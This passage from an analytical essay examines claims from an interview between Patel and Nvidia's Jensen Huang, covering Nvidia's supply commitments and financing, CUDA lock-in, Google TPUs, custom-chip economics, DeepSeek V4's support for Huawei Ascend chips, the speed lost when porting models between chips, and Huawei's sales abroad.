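This explains how Chinese companies can prefer Nvidia's chips and still buy Huawei's, but it doesn't resolve Huang's dilemma. A company that settles for its only choice ends up with something worse than it wanted, which is what the controls are supposed to achieve.

Patel pressed the point by saying that "better" means more compute, and more compute means a better model. Huang tried to avoid that conclusion with a different explanation. "No, it's just better," he said, because Nvidia's chips are easier to program and have a richer ecosystem. Ease of programming is a real advantage, but it also adds to capability. Engineers who spend less time struggling with their tools can run more experiments, and good software helps them use more of a chip's speed. A lab that sustained 40%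 of peak speed on one chip and 25% on another with the same peak would get 60% more work from the first.

Smith similarly asks why AI companies would pay the premiums that bring Nvidia up to $120 billion a year in profit if they could do just as well by wiring together cheap old chips. Huang's point about electricity is a partial answer, since computing per watt is worth more where power is scarce. But that makes it harder to explain why Chinese companies also want Nvidia's chips.

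Huang's two claims could both be true if Huawei could make as many chips as its customers wanted. Patel said that Huawei's 910C chip had a half to a third of the H200's performance, and Huang answered, "They use twice as many." With enough Huawei chips, Chinese labs without Nvidia would spend more money and use more electricity, but could still have the same total compute. If Huawei's suppliers are already making all they can, every Nvidia chip sold to China adds to the total, and Patel is right that each extra chip matters.

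## Nvidia's hold on its suppliers and customers

Nvidia also has more orders than it can fill. Before China came up, Patel asked whether Nvidia's real strength is that it has already booked the factories, and whether its largest customers will keep paying its prices once they can use their own chips.

### From a design file to a rack of servers

Patel opened with the view, which he called potentially naive, that Nvidia is "fundamentally making software that other people are manufacturing", because it sends a file to TSMC and other companies do the rest.

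The file describes the pattern of every layer of the chip. TSMC prints these patterns, one layer on top of another, onto discs of silicon called wafers, then cuts each wafer into small rectangles called dies. The dies that do the arithmetic are called logic. The HBM comes separately from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung.

TSMC joins the logic dies and memory stacks in a process called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". They sit side by side on a thin layer whose wiring is much finer than an ordinary circuit board's, which lets the memory supply data to the processor fast enough. That assembly goes onto a substrate, a small board that connects it to the rest of the machine. Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, then build the chips into servers and racks.

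Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026) lists suppliers for Vera Rubin, the generation Nvidia began shipping in 2026. TSMC makes the chips on its 5nm and 3nm processes and packages them using its CoWoS technology. Amkor and SPIL do further packaging, Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics make substrates, and Foxconn handles manufacturing. Nvidia's *How the World's Most Advanced AI Infrastructure Supply Chain Invents the Future* (2026) adds several more suppliers, including Lumentum and Coherent, which make optical parts, and dates the partnership with TSMC to 1998. Huang told Patel that Nvidia and TSMC have no legal contract and rely on "rough justice", with each side sometimes getting the better deal.

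A finished chip needs all of these parts. If Nvidia has logic dies for a million chips but memory for only 700,000, it can sell 700,000. So a competitor with an excellent design still has to secure memory, packaging and space in TSMC's factories, often from the same companies that supply Nvidia.

### Paying for capacity before it exists

A memory maker that builds a new production line spends billions of dollars years before the line produces anything to sell, and it is stuck with the line if demand falls in the meantime. A purchase commitment moves some of that risk to the buyer, who promises to take a certain amount of output or pay for reserved capacity. When parts are scarce, the commitment also prevents other buyers from getting the parts it covers.

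Patel said Nvidia's filings showed almost $100 billion of these commitments, and the chip research firm SemiAnalysis expected $250 billion. Nvidia passed that figure within months. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's November 17 filing. Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to long-term contracts for memory.

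In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%, so the goods it sold cost it about $29 billion. At that rate, the $390 billion would cover more than three years of costs. Nvidia is growing fast and will use it up sooner, though *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that some of its supply agreements run to the end of the decade. The total also overstates how many more chips Nvidia can make, because part of the increase only covers a sharp rise in memory prices.

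Huang agreed that the commitments are hard for anyone else to match, but he thought the less formal commitments mattered too. He said he had told the heads of supplier companies how big the industry would become and explained why. He said they invest for him rather than for somebody else because "I have the capacity to buy their supply and sell it through my downstream". His example was Micron, which believed his forecast early and invested heavily in HBM.

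The basic claim holds up well. No rival chip seller comes near $115.8 billion in a quarter, and a supplier would rather expand for a customer whose orders double every year. But by the autumn Nvidia was using money as well as persuasion. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes deals with six suppliers in which Nvidia put up billions to expand and reserve capacity for substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts through 2028. These deals suggest that Huang's forecasts alone were not enough to get the capacity built.

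The other half of the claim, that Nvidia can always sell what its suppliers make, has also come to depend on Nvidia's money. In April, Huang said he didn't want to be in the financing business. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, chief financial officer Colette Kress said the company had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs and was helping to arrange over $500 billion from outside investors for their data centres. She expected about a quarter of the next year's business to come from labs that Nvidia would support with its own balance sheet. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of credit for one site in Ohio, where OpenAI will use 4.25 gigawatts, according to Insider.

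Kress knew that some people would call this circular. She argued that Nvidia could move the chips to other customers if a lab failed to pay. That is convincing as long as Nvidia can sell every chip. But in a slump, many companies would have spare chips at once, and Nvidia would still owe its suppliers for parts. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's combined commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

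Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* makes the bluntest case for Patel's interpretation. It attributes Nvidia's dominance partly to buying so much capacity at TSMC and elsewhere that rivals can't get enough. It also reports that Huang had apparently begun to doubt whether the strategy was sustainable.

Huang's resignation as president and chief executive, which Nvidia announced on November 12, was a small test of how much Nvidia's hold on its suppliers and customers depended on him personally. Five days later Kress, by then interim chief executive, told investors that customers, suppliers and partners were "100% behind us", and Kerravala notes that TSMC's leaders were at Nvidia's offices that week. But an interim chief executive would almost certainly have said this anyway, and suppliers had had little time to reconsider.

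### How long a shortage lasts

Citing SemiAnalysis, Patel said that AI would take 60% of the output of TSMC's 3nm process, N3, in 2026 and 86% in 2027. He asked, "How do you double if you're the majority?"

Suppose TSMC makes 100 N3 wafers in the first year and AI companies get 60. If AI's share rises to 86% in the second year, TSMC has to make about 140 wafers to double the AI supply to 120. Up to this point, much of the growth has come from taking wafers away from phones and other products. Doubling again in the third year takes 240 wafers, so TSMC would have to raise output by more than 70% even if it gave AI companies every wafer. Growth in compute doesn't require the same growth in wafers, though, because newer nodes and designs that do more with each wafer relieve some of the pressure. Huang claimed an efficiency gain of 30 to 50 times between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations,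 but this is a manufacturer's figure and won't apply to every kind of work.

Huang's main answer was that no bottleneck in making chips lasts more than two or three years. When one part runs short, he said, "the industry swarms it". CoWoS had been a big worry, but after two years of repeated doubling, people had stopped talking about it. He said the same would happen with EUV machines, because once TSMC was convinced of the demand, it would convince ASML. "Once you can build one, you can build ten," he said, and from ten you can get to a million.

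That last part is too casual, because ASML sells a few dozen EUV machines a year and the machines depend on mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. Patel said that other guests had told him the opposite and that he didn't have the technical knowledge to judge. Huang replied that he was "talking to the expert". Huang is an expert, but he is also the one with the most to gain if suppliers believe they can and should expand.

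Later developments were mixed for Huang. In August, Nvidia forecast growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, while its customers' forecasts pointed to demand doubling. On those numbers, Nvidia could meet about 85% of demand, though the real gap could be smaller because customers who expect a shortage may ask for more than they need. Nvidia raised its forecast to roughly 75% in November. Kress had said in August that supply would be a bottleneck at least until the end of that fiscal year, 21 months after the interview. If the bottleneck ends then, Huang will have been right about the time limit.

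But the main problem had become memory, which Huang had said in April the industry now treated as mainstream. Kress told analysts in August that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise further. Nvidia forecast that its gross margin would fall from 75% to between 71% and 72% by the quarter ending in January. On expected revenue of $130 billion, that would reduce profit by more than $4 billion in three months. Three companies make the memory Nvidia needs, and they have evidently been able to charge it more despite its size.

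So each bottleneck may well clear within a few years, as CoWoS did, and buyers may still never see the end of the shortage because another part runs short next. Patel's worry was about growth in total compute. For that, it matters little which component is missing in a given year. (It also bears on exports, since an H200 sold to China uses memory from the same three companies.)

Huang told Patel that he worried more about energy. He said that a country can't build factories or data centres without it, and that energy projects "take a long time". He also said, partly as a joke, that plumbers and electricians were the hardest bottleneck.

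By August Huang was saying that a data centre's land, power and building often had to be secured "a couple, two, three years out", the same range he had given for chips. That is the time needed to secure a site, and new power stations and transmission lines can take longer. Nvidia's guarantee of $105 billion of credit for one campus also suggests that sites are hard to get. Energy may turn out to be the longer-lasting problem, as Huang said, but it wasn't what held back Nvidia's sales in 2026. The company blamed its own supply for limiting its growth that year, and said that its chips were fully used in every cloud.

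### Who needs CUDA

Scarce parts can keep rivals small for a few years, but Huang thinks CUDA will keep customers with Nvidia for longer. He called CUDA's ecosystem the company's "great treasure" and gave Patel three reasons.

The first is that so many people have used and debugged the software. When a program fails, a developer can usually assume that the mistake is in their own code and not in the mountain of code underneath. The second is the installed base. Several hundred million Nvidia GPUs are in use, so software written for one will run on a great many others, from data centres to robots. And every large cloud offers them, so a start-up that hasn't yet chosen a cloud can begin work on Nvidia's chips without closing off any options. (Huang's hopes for CUDA in China rest on the same habits.)

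Patel objected that 60% of Nvidia's revenue came from the five biggest hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest clouds, and that they have the resources to write their own kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out a single operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a particular chip. OpenAI's tool for writing kernels, Triton, can also produce code for chips other than Nvidia's. Patel added that AI should become very good at writing kernels, because a computer can easily check whether a kernel is correct and how fast it runs.

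Huang replied that Nvidia sends an enormous number of engineers to help the AI labs, who often double the speed of a lab's software. He compared a GPU to a Formula 1 car, which anyone can drive at a hundred miles an hour but few can push to its limit. He also said that most of the chips in the big clouds serve outside customers, who want Nvidia's chips.

The first reply is good evidence that Nvidia's engineers are valuable, but their skill is a different advantage from the installed base. OpenAI doesn't much care how many robots can run its kernels. Nvidia has to renew its engineering advantage with each new generation of chips by knowing them better than anyone else does. If AI becomes good enough at writing kernels, rivals can close the gap faster.

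On the second point, Patel said that the outside customers in those clouds are largely OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other labs that can also afford to switch. Huang said the premise was wrong, but the conversation moved to Anthropic before he explained why. Nvidia's November results partly support Huang. According to secwatch.observer, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data centre revenue, and smaller clouds, industry and other businesses for $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. The second group does depend more on Nvidia, because few of its members could design a chip. But Kress had said in August that hyperscalers were renting capacity from the smaller clouds to add to their own, so some of the $47.5 billion comes indirectly from the companies Patel was asking about.

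### "A unique instance, not a trend"

Google's TPU is the most serious alternative. Patel said arguably two of the three best models, Claude and Gemini, had been trained on it. He described the TPU as a big grid of multipliers that passes numbers from one to the next, which suits the long, predictable multiplications in AI. A GPU uses some of its area for circuits that let it handle less regular work.

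Huang answered that multiplication is only part of AI. He said that most of AI's progress comes from new algorithms, which need a chip that researchers can program freely, and that better transistors alone add only about 25% a year. His argument for flexibility is sensible, but if TPUs were too rigid for new ideas, the labs behind Claude and Gemini, two of the leading labs, would probably have fallen behind by using them.

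He also claimed that no platform beats Nvidia's on performance relative to the total cost of owning and running it, and complained that neither Google nor Amazon would enter its chips in the public benchmark InferenceMAX. Their absence is some evidence for his claim, but Google and Amazon have less need of a public benchmark because they mostly rent out their chips through their own clouds and can win a customer like Anthropic with a private quote and a trial run.

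Patel then pointed out that Anthropic had just announced a deal for several gigawatts of TPUs with Google and Broadcom, the chip company that works with Google on them. He asked why Anthropic would do that if Nvidia's chips were the best value.

Huang called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend." He argued that it accounts for 100% of the growth in TPUs and in Trainium, Amazon's AI chip.

Taken literally, this is wrong because Google uses TPUs for most of its own AI work, as Patel had just said. Huang presumably meant growth among outside customers. Patel brought up OpenAI, which had made deals with Nvidia's rival AMD and was developing its own chip. Huang said OpenAI was still "vastly Nvidia" and that companies often cancel such projects.

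OpenAI hadn't cancelled its custom chip by August. On Nvidia's call that month, the analyst Vivek Arya said that OpenAI and Anthropic were both designing custom chips, and that OpenAI had just claimed that one called Jalapeño was better than Blackwell. Huang replied that many of these chips only do inference, for one cloud or one service, while customers can use Nvidia's for every stage of a model's life and in any cloud.

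The same companies also kept buying from Nvidia:

- OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems.
- Amazon's cloud business, which has Trainium to sell, is adding 2 million Nvidia GPUs between the summer of 2026 and mid-2028.
- Meta agreed in October to use more of Nvidia's newest systems, while Nvidia put $3 billion into its share offering, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Invests $3 Billion in Meta, Locking In Next-Gen Hardware Demand* (2026).

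Huang was right that the big labs weren't about to abandon Nvidia, but wrong to treat Anthropic's interest in other chips as a one-off. The largest buyers now want both Nvidia's chips and alternatives. It is hard to tell from 2026 how far they would move away from Nvidia, because Nvidia sold nearly everything it could make. A lab that couldn't get enough GPUs had reason to take TPUs even if it preferred Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia lost little when it did. Customers' preferences would be clearer in a year when they could buy as many of either as they liked.

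Huang attributed the loss of Anthropic mostly to investment rather than chips. Google and Amazon invested billions in the company when it was young, and in return it used their compute. Huang had assumed that a lab could raise what it needed from venture capitalists, but he now realises that they would never have put $5 billion to $10 billion into one. "So that was my miss," he said, though he doubted that Nvidia could have afforded it at the time. Patel put Nvidia's later investments at up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic. In August, Huang told analysts that his only regret was that he "didn't invest more and sooner".

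This account is candid and probably explains how Anthropic started on other chips. It can't fully explain the April deal, because Anthropic already had Nvidia as an investor when it signed. By then Anthropic's engineers knew how to get good results from TPUs, so the difficulty of switching chips, which helps Nvidia elsewhere, helped Google.

### What a lower margin saves

Patel suggested that a lab might switch to a custom chip because Nvidia keeps about 70% of what it charges. The custom chip "just needs to be not more than 70% worse" than Nvidia's.

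At a 70% margin, a chip that costs Nvidia $30 to make sells for $100. A lab that could get a chip made for the same $30, with no markup, would get as much computing per dollar even if its chip performed only 30% as well as Nvidia's.

Huang said that most buyers don't face this choice, because they have to pay somebody to design the chip. He put the margin on custom chips at 65% and asked, "What are you really saving?" If that figure is right, he had the better argument, because the $30 chip would sell for about $86. The buyer would save 14%, and would lose by switching if the custom chip were more than 14% worse.

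Both sums leave out everything except the chip. Huang told analysts in August that a one-gigawatt data centre now costs about $60 billion, of which Nvidia's products account for about $40 billion. The other $20 billion, for things like land, buildings and power equipment, stays much the same whichever chips go inside. Suppose that the $40 billion carries a 70% margin throughout and that the alternative chips use as much power as Nvidia's. The limits then become much tighter:

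| Seller's margin | Price of a chip that costs $30 | How much worse it can be, counting only chips | How much worse it can be, counting the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $100 | 0% | 0% |
| 65% | $86 | 14% | about 10% |
| None | $30 | 70% | about 47% |

Electricity lowers the limits a little more. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt costs about $600 million a year, and five years of electricity would lower the 47% limit to about 44%. A weaker version of Patel's point still holds, since a lab that really paid no margin could do well with a chip a third worse than Nvidia's.

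Power matters more when a lab can't get enough of it. A lab with only one gigawatt and more customers than it can serve would lose nearly half its potential sales by installing chips that do 47% less work per watt. Those lost sales could easily exceed what it saved on the chips. This is why Huang kept bringing up how much revenue a data centre can earn from each gigawatt.

A company that switches to custom chips also has to make its software work on them. On $40 billion of hardware, a 14% saving is $5.7 billion, which would pay for a very large team of engineers. A start-up that spends $10 million on chips would save $1.4 million, and could spend all of that on a few engineers working for a year to move its software. Custom chips therefore make the most financial sense for the handful of companies Patel had in mind, which buy a great deal of what Nvidia sells.

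Nvidia is also raising its prices. Huang told Patel that other chipmakers charge more when demand is high, "but we just don't". In August, Kress said that price increases would take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027, to offset the cost of memory. She attributed much of the memory shortage to the AI boom. Customers will therefore pay more because of high demand, though much of the extra money will go to the memory makers. Google and Amazon need HBM for their chips too, so labs can't avoid that expense by switching to TPUs or Trainium.

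## Whether models built for Huawei chips would shut out American ones

Huang was confident that CUDA would stop customers outside China from leaving Nvidia, but he feared that Chinese labs would start building their models for Huawei's chips. He told Patel that the day DeepSeek "comes out on Huawei first" would be "a horrible outcome for our nation".

Huang didn't name a model or any Huawei software. Press coverage named the model V4, which DeepSeek released nine days after the interview appeared, and CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), Huawei's counterpart to CUDA.

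Patel asked why it would matter if a model were built for Huawei chips, since anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on any chip. Huang answered that DeepSeek might optimise its model for Huawei's design, which would put Nvidia's chips at a disadvantage. He accepted that a lab can move a model to different chips, but said "a lot of work has to go into it". He expected buyers in the Middle East and the global south to want the hardware that ran the models best "out of the box".

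A model built for Huawei chips would shut out American chips only if it lost enough speed on them to cancel their hardware lead. The loss would also have to last, because anyone who fixes it can share the fix with others.

### Fitting a model to a chip

Any chip with enough memory can store a model's parameters, but how fast it runs the model depends on the kernels that engineers write specifically for that chip.

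Kernels written in CUDA don't run on an Ascend chip, which divides up its work differently. The Ascend 950PR that Shan and Dylan Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, tested has 28 cores for multiplying tables of numbers and 56 for other arithmetic. A good kernel keeps both kinds busy. (Dylan Patel is the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the interviewer.)

Chips also differ in the number formats they can handle. V4 contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek stores the parameters of these experts in four bits each to save memory, and a chip with no circuits for four-bit numbers has to unpack them first. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes a port of the smaller V4 model to an older AMD chip and lists this unpacking among the main sources of overhead. With custom kernels, a single server still produced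 1,327 tokens per second for 64 users at once.

Memory layout matters because a kernel cuts big tables into tiles that fit into the small, fast memory beside the cores. The best tile size for one chip can be a poor choice for another. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports measurements of V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, on Huawei's Ascend 910C. The chip's multiplication cores were more than 90% busy during ordinary multiplication. But the arithmetic units sat mostly idle while the chip moved data for V4's unusual method of choosing which earlier parts of a text to look at.

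Finally, a model this large has to run on many chips, which constantly exchange results. Before the Shenzhen team tuned its system, these exchanges took up 52% of the chips' working time. Engineers try to hide them by having each chip calculate while it waits for data. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a condition for hiding them completely when the experts of V4-Pro are spread across chips:

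C / B ≤ 6,144 FLOP per byte

C is the chip's peak speed and B is the bandwidth of its connections. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second therefore needs about 163 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, and more would help little. DeepSeek offered this as advice to hardware makers in general, and any company, including Nvidia, can design for this ratio.

### DeepSeek V4 in April

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trailed the best models in reasoning by three to six months.

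Within hours, Huawei announced that all its Ascend supernodes, clusters of chips wired together to act as one machine, could run both models. The Chinese chipmaker Cambricon also supported the models on the first day. According to TrendForce, only Nvidia had offered first-day support for earlier models, and other chips had usually been months behind.

It is less clear which chips DeepSeek used for training. Huawei said its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which cites Reuters. Fortune (2026) went further, reporting that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend processors to train the new model. Huawei had an incentive to claim as much as it could, so its narrower statement is safer to rely on. Quartz noted that the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips was unknown, and the South China Morning Post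 noted that the leading Chinese models still depended on American chips for training.

V4 also ran on Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek had tested its method of spreading the model's experts across chips on both Nvidia's and Huawei's hardware. It published the CUDA version of the kernel for this method months before it released its kernel libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips. It also made sure that kernels written in TileLang, its preferred programming language, could match handwritten CUDA kernels bit for bit. This suggests that DeepSeek still treated Nvidia's platform as its standard.

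The launch on Nvidia's chips wasn't smooth, though. SemiAnalysis found that TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's software for running language models, did not work well with V4, and SemiAnalysis's staff had to repair part of the code themselves. The faulty code launched a kernel for V4's new way of linking its layers, so the problem probably came from the unfamiliar design rather than from tuning for Huawei. AMD's software also worked poorly for the first few days but improved greatly within a month.

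The outcome Huang feared did not occur in April, because DeepSeek's V4 came out on Huawei's chips and Nvidia's at about the same time. But Nvidia lost its usual head start, and a Chinese buyer could run V4 on Chinese hardware from the first day.

### From April to December

DeepSeek moved closer to Huawei over the rest of the year. In June, the Shenzhen government said that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had handled V4-Pro's post-training, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). Post-training adjusts a model already trained on a vast amount of text, and normally takes much less compute than the original training. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that month that Chinese chipmakers were doing well at inference but still struggling with training.

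On September 30, DeepSeek published Ascend support for TileLang and five of its software libraries. On December 1, it released DeepInfer, the code it uses to serve its newer V4.1 Flash model to customers on Huawei's Ascend 950. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the system handled substantial traffic and, during a two-hour sample, generated about 138 tokens per second for each user. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, which is quick partly because DeepSeek had already stored the results for most of the input. The figures don't include a comparison with Nvidia.

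DeepInfer is evidence for both Huang's and Patel's positions. DeepSeek now runs a commercial service on Huawei's chips, which is close to what Huang warned about. But the code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and DeepSeek released it for free under a licence that lets anyone adapt it.

Training a model on Ascend chips could be a bigger step, and DeepSeek plans to do so with V5, according to industry sources quoted in a Chinese newspaper and relayed by TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) puts the training in 2027. DeepSeek has not shown that it can train a leading model from scratch on them.

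Shan and Dylan Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. They describe a trade in which DeepSeek gets compute it can't buy elsewhere, and Huawei gets a leading lab to prove its chips and improve its software. This suggests that Huang was right, at least about DeepSeek, when he said in the interview that the controls had forced Chinese developers to focus on Chinese chips, and that "it has already happened".

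Models built for Huawei chips wouldn't necessarily shut out American ones. DeepSeek can use Huawei's chips for all its own work and still release models that run well on Nvidia's. If it stopped supporting Nvidia's chips, other people could adapt its models to run on them, and Nvidia would have a strong reason to pay for that.

### How much speed a port can lose

Suppose that an American chip is k times as fast as a Huawei chip when each runs software tuned for it. A model built for Huawei then loses a share L of its speed when somebody ports it to the American chip. The American chip still does k × (1 − L) times as much work as the Huawei chip, so it wins as long as

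L < 1 − 1/k

By Patel's comparison, the H200 is 2 to 3 times as fast as Huawei's 910C. A model ported to the H200 would have to lose 50% to 67% of its speed before the Huawei chip ran it faster.

Prices can change the answer. If the American chip costs p times as much, a buyer who wants the most work per dollar should choose it only if L is less than 1 − p/k:

| Speed of the American chip | Loss it can bear at the same price | At 1.5 times the price | At twice the price |
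|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times Huawei's | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 3 times Huawei's | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 5 times Huawei's | 80% | 70% | 60% |

These prices are only examples, but at these prices Huawei could win customers with a discount or a subsidy even if every model were ported perfectly. The calculations leave out electricity and buildings, which usually cost more per unit of work with slower chips.

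Measurements from 2026 give some idea of the loss. DeepSeek's special kernel for V4's experts made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, so a chip without it would lose 33% to 42% of its speed. For work that needs very quick responses, the loss could reach 49%. Even then, an H200 could compete at the same price, though only barely if k is 2.

The Shenzhen team found a bigger gap. Its Ascend chips reached 11.67% of their peak speed when training V4-Pro with a publicly available recipe, and 34.22% after months of tuning. Using the recipe unchanged therefore meant losing 66% of the speed the chips reached after tuning. Huang claimed that Nvidia's engineers can double or triple the speed of a lab's software, which would mean the lab had been losing a similar 50% to 67%.

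Nobody has tested this directly by tuning a model for Ascend as far as possible and then running it on Nvidia's chips with little further work. But these figures suggest that poorly fitted software can cancel a two- or threefold lead in hardware, so Huang was right to worry about buyers who choose whatever works without extra tuning.

The same figures suggest that such a loss need not last. The Shenzhen team nearly tripled its speed by July, and AMD fixed most of its problems with V4 in a month. Once one group has published a good port, a buyer in India or Kenya can download it. Huang's fear would come true only if the loss were large and nobody with the skills to fix it did so. Nvidia employs more people with those skills than anyone else.

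Patel also argued that Nvidia's hardware lead would grow. Nvidia will move to a 1.6nm process while Huawei's suppliers, without EUV, may still be at 7nm, so a model would have to fit Huawei's chips extraordinarily well to run better on them. Huang replied that process nodes matter less than people think. He said Blackwell was a 50-fold improvement over Hopper, though the transistors improved by only about 75%. On his numbers, better design and software account for the remaining factor of nearly 29.

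The point about nodes is fair, but it weakens his case. If design and software matter that much, and Nvidia is the best in the world at both, its lead over Huawei should grow even if Huawei reaches 5nm. To catch up, Huawei would need to match Nvidia's engineering as well as TSMC's manufacturing.

### Cars, phones and processors

Patel also argued that selling good products in China has not locked in Chinese customers before. Tesla and Apple both sold a lot there, and Chinese companies still came to dominate electric cars and smartphones. Huang answered with his contrast between cars and processors such as x86 and Arm.

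That is a better answer to the Tesla example than to the iPhone one. A phone is also a computing platform with its own developers, and Apple has a strong hold on its customers in the United States. Its hold is weaker in China, partly because people there do so much of their messaging and paying in WeChat. WeChat works much the same on any phone, so they can change the hardware and keep the software they care about.

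x86 has lasted for decades largely because businesses depend on a huge number of old programs. Many of these came from companies that no longer exist, and their users can't rebuild them for another processor. A language model needs far fewer programs, and the lab that built it has the source code for nearly all of them. Apple was in a similar position when it moved its Macs from x86 to Arm, which took it about three years because it controlled both the computers and their operating system.

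Anthropic has done something similar with AI chips. When Patel said that American labs already run their models on other companies' chips, Huang objected that the models "don't run better" there. Patel gave the example of Anthropic, which uses GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, and Huang replied only that changing chips takes a lot of work. But Anthropic isn't locked in if its models run well enough on the other chips for it to keep renting them, even if they don't run better.

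Huang's comparison works better for smaller customers. A hospital or a robotics company may use dozens of programs that outsiders wrote for CUDA, and it has nobody to rewrite them. These customers give CUDA's installed base much of its value, and CANN has no comparable base outside China. Even inside China, Ascend's developers long faced high barriers and slow returns when adapting software tuned for CUDA, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

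### Coding agents and the cost of switching

AI may make switching chips cheaper for everybody. In *ForgeTrain* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote the software that trains a model, with a separate version for each combination of model and chip. The agents started with an empty repository and an established program to copy. They first had to reproduce that program's results bit for bit. They could then rewrite anything to make their version faster, as long as the trained model stayed just as good. No human took part after the process began.

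The agents beat the established software in all seven combinations, five on Nvidia's H100 and two on Huawei's Ascend 910, by 4.7% to 33.2%. They needed roughly 12 to 20 rounds of work to overtake it on the H100 and 3 to 5 on Ascend, where both gains were above 15%. Ascend's standard software probably left more room for improvement. In one longer run on H100s, the agents matched the established software after about ten hours.

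The models were small, with at most 16 billion parameters, and the agents had a working program for each chip to learn from. The result shows that agents can write fast, correct code for both companies' chips with the same method, but it isn't quite a test of porting, because they didn't translate CUDA software into CANN. Working on a model a hundred times larger, the Shenzhen team also used an AI agent to speed up its most troublesome Ascend kernels.

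If AI agents can quickly adapt a Chinese model to Nvidia's chips, Huawei can't use open models to lock the rest of the world into its own chips, as Huang fears. But the same ability would also weaken his case for selling Nvidia's chips in China. Agents could move software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's just as quickly, so the sales would do less to keep Chinese developers on the American tech stack.

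TileLang has a similar effect. DeepSeek writes most of V4's kernels in it, and since September engineers have been able to turn TileLang code into programs for Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's without rewriting the code from scratch, though they still have to tune the result for each chip.

### Ascend outside China

Huang's warning was about the rest of the world, so the best test is whether anyone outside China is choosing Huawei. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that foreign customers could rent Ascend 950 clusters from November 30, two months after Chinese customers could.

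At least some of this computing takes place in China. A cluster of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for foreign customers opened in a city on China's southern coast in November and cost about $150 million, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. Huawei can sell computing abroad this way without shipping any chips. But it locks customers in less, because a company that only sends questions to a model over the internet needn't know what chip the model runs on and can easily change suppliers.

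Huawei has talked about selling the chips themselves in several regions. In June, its cloud chief for Latin America said it was considering the region, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026). The Straits Times (2026), in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, names Malaysia and Egypt as other possible markets.

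Malaysia was the furthest along of these. Bloomberg reported in September that its government was leaning towards the Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth about $494 million, though it had signed nothing. Stan (2026) writes in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* that no foreign government had openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones before.

The US government had warned in 2025 that using the 910C anywhere in the world could break its export rules. That makes Huawei's slow progress abroad harder to interpret, because some buyers may have stayed away out of fear of the US government rather than a preference for Nvidia. Huawei's newest chips were also still in limited production in September, so it had few to spare for export. Huang told Patel that the damage would show in "a few years time", so eight months is too short to prove him wrong.

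## Whether China already has enough computing power

Huawei had few chips to spare for buyers abroad, yet Huang told Patel that China had plenty at home. Whether it has enough depends on what the chips are for. Training one model as good as Mythos Preview takes much less compute than running a million copies of it. Keeping up with American labs that train new models all year takes even more. Huang and Patel kept switching between these uses, so the figures one man cited often didn't address the other's point.

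### One training run

Huang said that Anthropic had trained Mythos on "fairly mundane capacity, and a fairly mundane amount of it", and that such capacity was "abundantly available in China". He gave no number. Nvidia sells to Anthropic and has invested in it, so he may have known more than outsiders did. But Anthropic also uses Google's and Amazon's chips, and had no obvious reason to tell him how many of those it used.

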